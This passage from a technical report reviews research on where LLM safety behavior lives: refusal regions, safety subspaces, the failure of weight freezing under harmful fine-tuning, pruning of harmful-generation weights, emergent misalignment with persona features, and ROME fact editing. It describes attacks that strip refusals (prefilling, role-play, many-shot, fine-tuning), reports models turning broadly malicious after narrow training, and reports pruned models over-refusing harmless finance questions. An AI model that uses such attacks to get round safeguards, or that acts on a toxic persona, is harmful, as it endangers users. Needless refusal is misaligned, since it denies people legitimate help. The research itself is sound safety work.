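- SafeNeuron selects rows and columns of the weight matrices that matter for every harmful question in a dataset.
- NLSR selects weights inside an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while the original model stays fixed.
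- SafeLayer selects a run of consecutive layers in the middle of the model.

For each of the first three, they ran the search on ten datasets, the one from the original work and nine new ones of the same size drawn from a large public collection of harmful questions. They then measured the overlap among the ten regions using intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights found in every region divided by the number found in at least one. Identical regions have an IoU of 1. If two searches return 100 weights each and share 60, the union contains 140 weights and the IoU is 60/140, or about 0.43.

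The table gives the range across the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models tested. The last column excludes from each region the weights that the same method also selected for ordinary instructions.

| Method | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap without utility weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama 3 and Qwen | 0.39–0.45 | 0.08–0.09 |
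| NLSR, Mistral | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Li and colleagues describe the overlap as low to moderate and conclude that the methods find patterns specific to each dataset. The first column is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because overlap among ten sets at once is a much stricter test than overlap between pairs. Adding another set can lower the score but never raise it. Suppose each set has 100 weights, of which 60 appear in all ten sets and 40 appear in no other set. Every pair then scores 60/140, or 0.43, but the ten together score 60/460, or 0.13.

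With SNIP, the overlap score was 0.29 for the top 1 percent of weights in Llama 2 7B. As many as 80 of every 100 weights in a region could therefore be common to all ten regions, since 80 shared weights out of 280 distinct ones gives 0.29. The shared portion is smaller if the remaining weights also recur in several regions, but it can't be much below 30 of every 100. Ten random selections of 1 percent would have practically nothing in common, so the searches do agree on some weights.

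The weights they agree on seem to be largely general-purpose, though. In Llama 2 7B, removing the utility weights lowered SafeNeuron's overlap from 0.62 to 0.16. Some of the original overlap probably also comes from how the scores are calculated. Wanda multiplies by the size of each weight, which is the same for every dataset, so very large weights tend to rank highly on all of them. The second column is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed safety region, even allowing for the strict measure.

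The choice of datasets can also make a region look more stable than it is. Li and colleagues measured how the overlap changed as they added datasets one at a time, using SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B with utility weights removed. When they started with the original dataset, adding the tenth dataset lowered the overlap by only 3.3 percent, so it appeared to be converging. When they added the original dataset last, it lowered the overlap by 23.7 percent. The other nine datasets all came from one collection and were nearly identical in average meaning, so their regions overlapped more with one another than with the original's.

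They then built datasets on single subjects, such as drugs, cybercrime and human trafficking. With SNIP and Wanda, the regions overlapped more when the datasets were closer in meaning (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77, from only ten pairs of datasets). With SafeNeuron the correlation was weak, at 0.12 to 0.28, so subject matter can't explain all of the disagreement.

SafeLayer failed in a different way. Its first stage finds the layers where activations for harmful and harmless questions start to diverge, and Li and colleagues reproduced this on all ten datasets. Its second stage looks for exact boundaries by scaling the weights of candidate layers up or down and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published counts, and in Llama 3 8B the boundary came out at layer 13, 16 or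 28 depending on the question set. They had to write their own code to judge refusals, which may explain why their counts differed, but it would not explain why the boundary varied, since they used the same code for every question set.

### Subspaces instead of weights

Directions in weight space may be a better unit than individual weights. Many small weight changes could together move a model along one direction, much as many neurons can write along one direction in the residual stream. Several proposed defenses are based on the assumption that safety training moves a model within a small subspace spanned by a few such directions, and that later training could then avoid this subspace.

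Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, then used singular value decomposition to break each matrix of differences into directions, ranked by how much of the change each explains. They took the top k directions as the candidate safety subspace. They built a second candidate from base models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers.

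In their first experiment, they fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 math problems or on 4,000 harmful answers. They kept only the part of each weight update Δ that lay in the subspace,

Δ' = UUᵀΔ

where the columns of U are the top k directions. They compared this with subspaces of the same size made of random directions. If the subspace were specific to safety, restricting an update to it should preserve much of the harmful training and little of the math training. The table shows two of their models, with a quarter of the directions kept. Harmfulness runs from 1 to 5.

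| Model and measure | Before fine-tuning | Top directions | Random directions | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, math accuracy | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.16–0.17 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.05–3.11 | 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B, math accuracy | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 3.41 |

The top directions had more effect than random ones on both measures. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that *any* training changes behavior effectively along these directions, and that they amplify useful and harmful behavior alike. Llama 3.2 1B fits that description well. Llama 2 7B fits it less well, because the advantage of the top directions was considerably larger for harm. They preserved 36 percent of the rise in harmfulness, against 10 percent for random ones, but 40 percent of the gain in math, against 30 percent. That difference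 could be noise or a weak sign of something specific to safety, but a defender still could not remove these directions without also losing useful behavior.

The second experiment reversed the test by fine-tuning the models on a mixture of 80 percent math and 20 percent harmful answers, then removing the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did math accuracy, and removing random directions gave a tradeoff at least as good. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed stable in the two models checked, so broad damage to the models does not explain the result.

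They next asked whether some other safety subspace might exist. They compared the main directions of three updates (alignment training, harmful fine-tuning and math fine-tuning) using a measure of overlap that is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 for identical ones. If a safety subspace existed, one would expect alignment and harmful fine-tuning to share it, since they push safety in opposite directions. But that pair never had the highest overlap. In the aligned models, math and harmful fine-tuning overlapped most. This comparison is confounded because both of those updates start from the same aligned model, while alignment starts from the base model. The confound doesn't explain the result in the models they had trained only on safe answers, where the math update overlapped most with the safety update.

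The last experiment examined activations instead of weights. It compared the subspaces that the models' activations occupied on 5,000 math prompts and on two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The subspaces for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the subspace for the math prompts.

This doesn't contradict the evidence for a refusal direction. Suppose harmful prompts lie at +3 along r and harmless prompts at −3. A simple probe could separate the two sets perfectly, but both lie on the same line, so a measure of subspace overlap would give 1. Ponkshe and colleagues say their results are compatible with steering. They accept that a given model has directions that strongly control refusal, but reject the claim that such directions form a stable subspace devoted to safety.

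### No fixed region, or a poor search?

Li and colleagues leave both explanations open. Safety may not depend on a fixed set of weights, because the parts involved vary with the request or because other parts take over when some are lost. Or such a set may exist, but current methods are too crude to find it.

The methods are crude. SNIP estimates the effect of removing one weight at a time, so it can miss weights that matter only in combination, like the heads in the earlier toy example. Li and colleagues matched the size of the original dataset, so their SNIP and Wanda searches each ranked billions of weights from only 128 examples. Ponkshe and colleagues considered only linear subspaces. None of the three groups tested a model with more than 13 billion parameters.

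The evidence seems to best fit a reading between these two, in which removing any one of many small sets of weights is enough to break refusal and no single set is uniquely responsible for it. In the toy example, removing heads 1 to 5 stops refusal and so does removing heads 6 to 10, though the two sets have an IoU of 0. Overlap doesn't measure whether two regions do the same job. A more direct test would be to delete the region found with questions about drugs and check whether the model still refuses questions about fraud. If it answers them, the regions are interchangeable, and low overlap is no reason to doubt that each one matters.

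Other work suggests that a few directions of change in the weights can matter a great deal for refusal, even if no fixed set of weights does. Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive the model's probability of refusing is to small changes in its weights. Within blocks of weights, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49 percent of the measured sensitivity, compared with 27 percent for answers to science questions.

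### What this means for freezing

If the second reading is right, better searches should eventually make freezing work. Until then, a developer could compensate for an imprecise search by freezing far more weights than necessary. Wei and colleagues had already tried something close to this in 2024, when they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on harmless instructions while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model then failed to refuse.

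| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two-thirds of all weights, chosen for their importance to safety, made little difference after fine-tuning on 50 examples, even though a set that large should include most of any safety region that exists. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

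The toy example shows why even identifying the region perfectly might not help. If all ten heads are frozen, they still write a total of 4 along r, but fine-tuning can train an eleventh head to write −3. The total then falls to 1, below the threshold of 2, and the model answers. Guo and colleagues observed something similar in a real model. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the signal for refusing still rose through the layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and higher. Finding the weights that produce refusals therefore doesn't identify all the weights that later fine-tuning could use to override them.

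Defenses that steer updates away from a sensitive subspace, without freezing particular weights, can also fail as training continues. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, training that initially avoids such a subspace will curve into it. Early in training, the drift into the subspace grows at least as t², where t is training time, and the harm grows with the square of the drift, so the harm grows at least as t⁴. At that rate, doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16. The theorem assumes a model that starts out optimally aligned, or close to it, so the exact rate matters less than the warning that the first updates are a poor guide to later ones, and a defense that checks only those would miss the drift.

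SafeLayer's developers reported that freezing their layers preserved refusals, but they did not test it against deliberately harmful training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran that test on six models in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, using a different method to locate the layers. Freezing helped in several models when the training data contained only a few harmful examples. With a hundred, it failed in all six, and the damage appeared in layers above the frozen ones. For now, freezing may protect a developer whose data contain a few harmful examples by accident, but it does not stop someone who can add more.

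## The weights that produce harmful answers

The searches described so far looked for the weights behind refusals. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights a model uses to produce harmful answers, such as malware, when it doesn't refuse. They found that setting about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of a model's weights to zero (roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduces its ability to give such answers, even after an attacker has disabled its refusals.

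### Keeping the sign of the score

The method adapts the SNIP score, which multiplies a weight by the gradient of the loss and discards the sign. Orgad and colleagues keep the sign:

I(w) = average of w × ∂L/∂w

If L is the loss on a harmful answer, the score of a weight w is w × ∂L/∂w, and setting w to zero changes L by approximately the negative of that score. If w is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.02, the score is −0.01, and removing the weight would raise the loss by about 0.01. A weight with a negative score therefore helps produce the answer. Pruning weights with positive scores would make the model more harmful, because those weights suppress the answer.

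To get harmful answers for scoring the weights, the researchers pruned away the refusals of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B, then recorded each model's answers to 412 harmful requests. They also scored every weight on 412 ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign of the score, because a weight that strongly affects ordinary answers in either direction is worth protecting. Finally, they took a set difference, as Wei and colleagues had, pruning the weights that ranked highest for harmful answers except any that also ranked high for ordinary ones.

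The subtraction probably removes most of the candidates. In Llama, the candidates were 0.004 percent of the weights. If no more than 0.001 percent remained, at least three-quarters of the candidates were also important for ordinary instructions. Writing a harmful answer uses mostly the same weights as writing any other answer, and only the remainder is separable. Orgad and colleagues therefore say the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient; a model that kept only those weights would collapse.

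### How much harmful ability pruning removes

Safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests, so the researchers attacked them before measuring anything. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives high scores only to answers that both comply with the request and are specific. The table shows the scores before and after pruning for three of the eight attacks.

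| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation plus a role-playing instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 invented examples of the model complying | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

In a harder test, the researchers removed the refusals by pruning and also wrote the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue, an attack called prefilling. On 150 requests from a dataset not used to find the weights, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned 14B Qwen model scored 0.13, but the pruned 32B model still scored 0.46. On held-out requests from the same dataset as the scoring examples, pruning could cut scores by 92 to 97 percent under the same kind of attack, while lowering trivia accuracy by at most 10 points.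 The effect generalizes only partly to requests from a different dataset, although different prefilled openings may account for some of the gap.

A pruned model usually refuses if it still can, even when its answer already has a harmful opening. If it can no longer refuse, it often produces broken text, such as one character repeated over and over.

Two controls suggest that the choice of weights matters. Pruning random weights from the same matrices, matched in number and size, changed almost nothing. Pruning the next-ranked weights instead of the top-ranked ones reduced harmful answers by less, especially in the Qwen models. A weight's importance therefore seems to decline gradually with rank.

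The pruned models mostly kept their general abilities, with the largest losses in following instructions. They also became too cautious. Llama refused 2 percent of harmless personal finance questions before pruning and 70 percent after. The Qwen models usually answered, but the 14B model apologized first in 73 percent of cases and the 32B model in 46 percent. Financial advice is close to things that models learn to refuse, such as help with insider trading. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics would not detect this damage.

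### Transfer between kinds of harm

Orgad and colleagues tested whether different kinds of harm depend on separate weights by scoring weights on one kind of harm and testing the pruned model on another. They first removed requests that belonged to both kinds, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. In almost every pairing, pruning the weights found with one kind of harm substantially reduced the other. Pruning the malware weights, for example, also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical violence.

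The weight sets for two kinds of harm also overlapped far more with each other than either did with the set found from trivia questions, where the overlap was close to zero.

The weights that produce harmful answers are few, but they are spread across many layers. The researchers searched for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which pruning worked as well as pruning across the whole model. Five to seven layers, or 11 to 16 percent of the total, were enough to disable refusal. For harmful answers, pruning had to cover half the layers in Llama, and half was not enough in the two Qwen models.

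### Producing harm and understanding it

To test whether models can recognize harmful content without producing it, Orgad and colleagues asked the pruned models whether a request was harmful and why. Because they tended to refuse even these questions, the researchers supplied the first words of the reply. The refusal rates in the table come from separate runs without those words.

| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen 14B before | Qwen 14B after |
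|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests labeled harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests labeled harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Refusals to explain | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Trivia accuracy | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

Pruning nearly eliminated harmful generation and preserved much of the models' understanding, but not all of it. Llama misclassified almost a third of harmless requests as harmful, and scores for Qwen's explanations fell by more than a point on a five-point scale. Without the supplied opening, both pruned models refused nearly every request for an explanation, so neither would be much use as a moderator.

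Pruning can also reduce either refusal or harmful generation while leaving the model able to do the other. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as evidence that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. In Llama, pruning the refusal weights lowered the refusal rate from 85 to 6 percent, and the model then produced harmful answers.

This result follows partly from how the sets were defined. In their main refusal experiment, Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights with the most positive scores on harmful answers, while the generation weights have the most negative scores, so the two sets cannot share a weight, whatever the model's structure. The behavioral evidence is more informative, particularly the finding that generation stays impaired after the researchers also remove refusals.

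Refusing harmful requests and understanding harm are harder to separate. After the same refusal pruning, Llama labeled 39 percent of harmless requests harmful, and Qwen recognized only 63 percent of harmful ones. After more aggressive pruning, Qwen wrote fluent but absurd explanations, such as that a request to pirate software was harmful because "pirate software" might mean games about pirates. Pruning Llama's explanation weights also made its harmful answers incoherent, so being able to remove one ability without damaging another doesn't guarantee that the reverse is possible. No setting removed Llama's ability to detect harm without broader damage.

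After fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples, the pruned models largely resumed generating harmful answers, which suggests that pruning had not erased the underlying knowledge. But the recovery was incomplete. A second grader, which rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, gave the unpruned models a median of 9 out of 10 after the same training and generally gave the pruned models lower scores. When asked for a tool that writes fake reviews, the unpruned model listed the tool's features and the sites it would support, while the pruned model gave a name and a one-sentence description.

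### How alignment training makes harm separable

Orgad and colleagues suspect that safety training creates this arrangement. Their evidence comes partly from OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. The early stages train the model to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate good answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer better answers over worse ones, and reinforcement learning comes last.

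At each stage, the researchers tested how much pruning could reduce harmful answers without lowering accuracy on trivia questions by more than 10 points. The second column shows the reduction when they only prefilled the answer, and the third shows it when they also removed refusals.

| Checkpoint | Prefilling | Prefilling, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47% | – |
| Further text training | 55% | – |
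| Long-text training | 78% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Preference optimization | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

The third column shows that after supervised fine-tuning, pruning works mainly by making the model refuse more. Without those refusals, most of the benefit disappears. After preference optimization, pruning instead directly damages the model's ability to produce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues propose that training first installs a refusal mechanism and later compresses the parts that matter for harmful answers into a smaller, more separable set.

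Other models fit this account. With a loss of at most 5 points, pruning reduced harmful answers by 92 percent in the safety-trained Llama but by 48 percent in its pretrained version. Mistral 7B Instruct learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, and once its refusals were removed, pruning reduced its harmful answers by only 40 percent, even with a loss of up to 10 points. The pretrained Qwen models already refuse many harmful requests, so their training data probably included some alignment examples, which would explain why pruning works well on them even though they are only pretrained.

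These results don't isolate the cause, because each OLMo checkpoint had more training of every kind than the last, and preference data cover much besides safety. The 10-point allowance is also large for a model that starts at about 44 percent. With a 5-point limit, the last two figures in the third column fall to 83 and 73 percent. Model size matters too. In the Qwen family, harmful generation was inseparable at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with considerable damage to the model at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion. A controlled experiment would train two copies of one model on matched data, with and without the safety examples, and prune both.

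### Factual knowledge as a control

If the same procedure could remove any ability, the results would be weak evidence about harm in particular. Orgad and colleagues therefore scored weights using answers to 1,000 trivia questions and tried to remove factual recall. They could not do so cleanly in any of the three models. As factual accuracy fell, harmful generation fell roughly in proportion.

This shows that the method does not make everything look separable. It is weaker evidence that facts and harmful behavior have different structures. A specific harmful answer needs facts, and StrongREJECT gives low scores to vague answers, so removing facts from a model should make it worse at harmful answers wherever the facts are stored. Trivia also covers nearly every subject, so the experiment does not show whether one subject, or one fact, could be removed without the others.

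### Emergent misalignment

The harmful answers measured so far are ones that users ask for, but models can also learn to give them without being asked to. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In this effect, called emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave broadly. When they presented the same sort of code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the content of the code can't be the whole cause.

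A plausible explanation is that the training strengthens something the model already has. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and found broad misalignment each time. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare activations before and after fine-tuning, and steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.

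Ten features controlled misalignment especially well. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Its activity perfectly separated the aligned and misaligned models in the study. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives a model many characters it can imitate, and that playing a malicious one is an easy way to fit examples of bad advice.

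They also describe concurrent work by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who subtracted average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made several misaligned models more aligned.

The misbehavior varies, though. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm did increase errors. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice activated different mixtures of features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a 2026 paper, found that the same categories of features, including sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, were amplified in every model it examined, although most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment. This pattern resembles the one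 proposed for refusal, with a shared core and more specific additions.

Orgad and colleagues asked whether the shared core also depends on few weights. They used three sets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and risky investments, and worked in steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on 5,000 examples from one set.
2. Collect its answers to 1,000 further prompts from that set and use them to score the weights.
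3. Prune the highest-scoring weights from the original model, again sparing those that ordinary tasks need.
4. Fine-tune the pruned model on bad advice and ask it open-ended questions.

An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data. Without the last condition, reckless financial advice from a model trained to give it would look like generalization.

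Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in every model and subject. In most cases, pruning the weights found with one subject also worked when the model was trained on another. Pruning random weights did not help. The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on, about as strongly as unpruned ones, so pruning had mainly limited how far the behavior spread. It sometimes damaged the model's other abilities more than pruning for harmful answers did. For example, pruning the extreme-sports weights made the 14B Qwen model considerably worse at coding.

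Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied activations in the same model. The unmodified model read identical text under instructions describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and the differences in activations spanned similar subspaces across four unrelated domains. Removing that subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random one had no effect. But removing the persona subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior. It therefore did not separate the broad misalignment from the narrow behavior, whereas Orgad and colleagues' weight pruning did.

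Emergent misalignment and harmful answers each seem to have their own small set of weights. An earlier version of Orgad and colleagues' paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, proposed roughly that if harmful abilities share a compact set of weights, training that engages the set in one area could trigger harm everywhere. The later experiments count against a simple form of this idea. Pruning the weights for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less than pruning the weights found from bad advice.

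There is also some doubt about how stable the phenomenon is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) induced misalignment with narrow training but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but most of that effect came from differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper also reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures. The steering and pruning results are harder to dismiss as artifacts because they include interventions and controls, but they cover few models and training sets.

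### Why these weights overlap when refusal regions do not

Orgad and colleagues found substantial overlap between the weights for different kinds of harm. But in the test described earlier, Li and colleagues found little overlap between safety regions identified from different datasets. The two studies differ in what they scored, how they scored it and how they measured overlap.

Li and colleagues searched for weights that support refusals, while Orgad and colleagues searched for weights that support harmful answers. The searches for harmful-answer weights gave the more consistent result, even though refusals read much the same whatever the request, while a hateful essay and a piece of malware have little in common. This would make sense if models have many ways to trigger a refusal but produce different kinds of harmful content through some shared late step. The experiments have not identified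 such a step, and the harmful weights are spread across layers, which makes a single one unlikely.

Keeping the sign when averaging a weight's scores across answers favors weights that act consistently. Suppose weight A scores −0.01 on each of four answers, while weight B alternates between −0.02 and +0.02. B averages 0.02 and ranks above A if the sign is ignored, but averages zero and drops out if the sign is kept. A score that ignores the sign can therefore select weights whose effects vary from one example to the next, and which weights it selects would probably change with the dataset. The sets also differ in size. One of the sizes Li and colleagues used, 1 percent of the weights, is at least a thousand times the share of the model that Orgad and colleagues pruned.

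Li and colleagues measured the overlap of all ten regions at once, while Orgad and colleagues compared two at a time, layer by layer, which gives higher values. The two groups also judged overlap by different standards. An overlap of 0.3 seems low if the expected value is 1, but high compared with a control near zero.

Differences in measurement could explain much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Orgad and colleagues also tried scoring refusals with the sign kept, and pruning the resulting weights failed to remove refusal properly. They succeeded only by pruning the weights that suppress harmful answers, or by using the older method, which removes about 2,600 times as many weights. They tested function as well as overlap, and found that pruning weights identified with one kind of harm also disabled other kinds. Li and colleagues did not run the equivalent test for refusal.

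## How facts are recalled and where they can be edited

Orgad and colleagues pruned away most of a model's harmful answers but could not remove its answers to trivia questions as cleanly, which suggests that factual knowledge is diffuse. Earlier, in 2022, another group changed a model's answer about a single fact by editing one matrix in one layer. The two results are compatible because changing an answer and removing the knowledge behind it are different tasks.

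### Lookup and extraction

A model that completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" has to combine a subject (Beats Music) with a relation (ownership). In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced this process in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each.

The first stage, lookup, takes place at the last token of the subject's name, where the MLP layers add information about the subject to the residual stream. To see what they add, Geva and colleagues converted the stream at that position into token scores and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Iron Man, these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of a subject's top tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers at that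 position reduced this share by about 88 percent, while zeroing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 percent.

When the relation comes after the subject, the model processes the subject first, so lookup there can't depend on the relation. The vector at the subject's position therefore holds many facts at once, and the right answer does not stand out. When a later attention layer retrieved the answer, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th among the tokens at that position.

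In the second stage, extraction, attention heads in the upper layers carry the requested attribute to the last position in the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Blocking attention from that position to the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the relation lowered it by 35 to 45 percent and had the most effect in earlier layers, so the relation seems to arrive first and determine what the heads extract.

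In 68 percent of prompts, at least one attention layer wrote a vector whose top token was the final answer, compared with 31 percent for MLP layers, so attention is the main route but not the only one. Attention heads also store some facts. In 30 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, a head's own weights linked the subject to the answer, and these links were spread over 150 heads. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) similarly describes several independent mechanisms whose outputs add up to the right answer.

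### Inside the lookup

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to explain the lookup stage neuron by neuron. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. They found they could discard most of the early network. Two attention layers gather the tokens of the athlete's name, and five MLP layers turn them into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. This reduced version was right 86 percent of the time on a filtered set of athletes.

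They could not break the lookup down any further. A classifier trained to predict the sport from the residual stream became steadily more accurate through the five layers, with no sudden jump, and no small group of neurons accounted for the lookup. They also rejected the hypothesis that the first layers give each name an arbitrary code and the later ones use that code to look up the sport.

Nanda and colleagues think this failure is unsurprising because knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball. There is therefore no general rule for the network to learn or for researchers to find. However, they had only 1,500 facts to explain about 50,000 neurons, and a larger set might have revealed more structure. In this case, the result of the lookup lies along a few directions at one position, but the computation that produces it is spread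 across many neurons.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had earlier developed causal tracing to find the activations that matter for a fact. It uses three runs of the same model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
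3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation.

The activation's indirect effect is how much of the answer's probability it brings back:

indirect effect = P(answer, restored) − P(answer, corrupted)

If the probability of "Seattle" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.0 after corruption and 0.4 after restoration, the indirect effect is 0.4.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, corruption lowered the answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. When Meng and colleagues held the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values, restoring the state at the lowest layers lost its effect. This agrees with later evidence that MLP layers retrieve most of the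 factual information.

Tracing is less precise about which layer stores a fact. The residual stream at layer 15 includes everything earlier layers wrote, so restoring it shows that the information is present by layer 15, but not which layer stored it. When researchers trace MLP outputs, they usually restore a window of five or ten adjacent layers at once. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) restored one layer at a time in runs where the model was processing a wrong answer, and found no layer or band of layers that recovered the correct answer. According to the paper, this could mean either that the process is distributed or that single-layer tests miss a localized one.

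### Editing one fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues then tested their account by editing weights. Their method is called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats an MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The layer's neuron activations at the last token of the subject are the key k, and its second matrix, W, turns them into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, which is the value:

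v = Wk

To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key k\* for the subject by averaging the neuron activations over 50 short random texts that end in its name. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix so that k\* produces v\*:

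Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that records how keys usually vary. The formula is easier to understand from its effect on some other key k:

Ŵk = Wk + s(v\* − Wk\*), where s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

For the edited subject, s is 1 and the output is exactly v\*. For any other subject, s is the fraction of the change that spills over to it. Suppose keys have only two entries, k\* is (1, 1), and the first entry usually varies more, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A subject with key (1, 0) then has s = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Without C, s would be 0.5. ROME thus reduces spillover along directions that many subjects use but increases it along rarer ones.

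The added matrix is called "rank one" because it is a single column times a single row. In GPT-2 XL, about 8,000 numbers describe the change, but it can alter all of the roughly 10 million weights in W. By this report's definitions, the edit is concentrated in layers and directions but diffuse in weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) identifies the edited layer from a recognizable trace that the edit leaves.

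Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts they built for the purpose. They made 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, testing the model after each one. The model almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and did so on 96 percent of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer still had the higher probability 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent before editing. With ordinary fine-tuning of one layer instead, the figure was 40 percent.

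These scores are somewhat lenient, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, even if it isn't the model's first choice. ROME also changes a fact in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle outside Seattle may still name it when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, because that association needs a separate edit.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

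Edits generalized best at around layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, close to the peak that tracing had found at layer 15. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. But both peaks were averages over many facts. If tracing locates individual facts, editing layer 17 should work better for a fact that traces to layer 17 than for one that traces to layer 5.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly, edited each with ROME at nine different layers, and measured the rewrite score:

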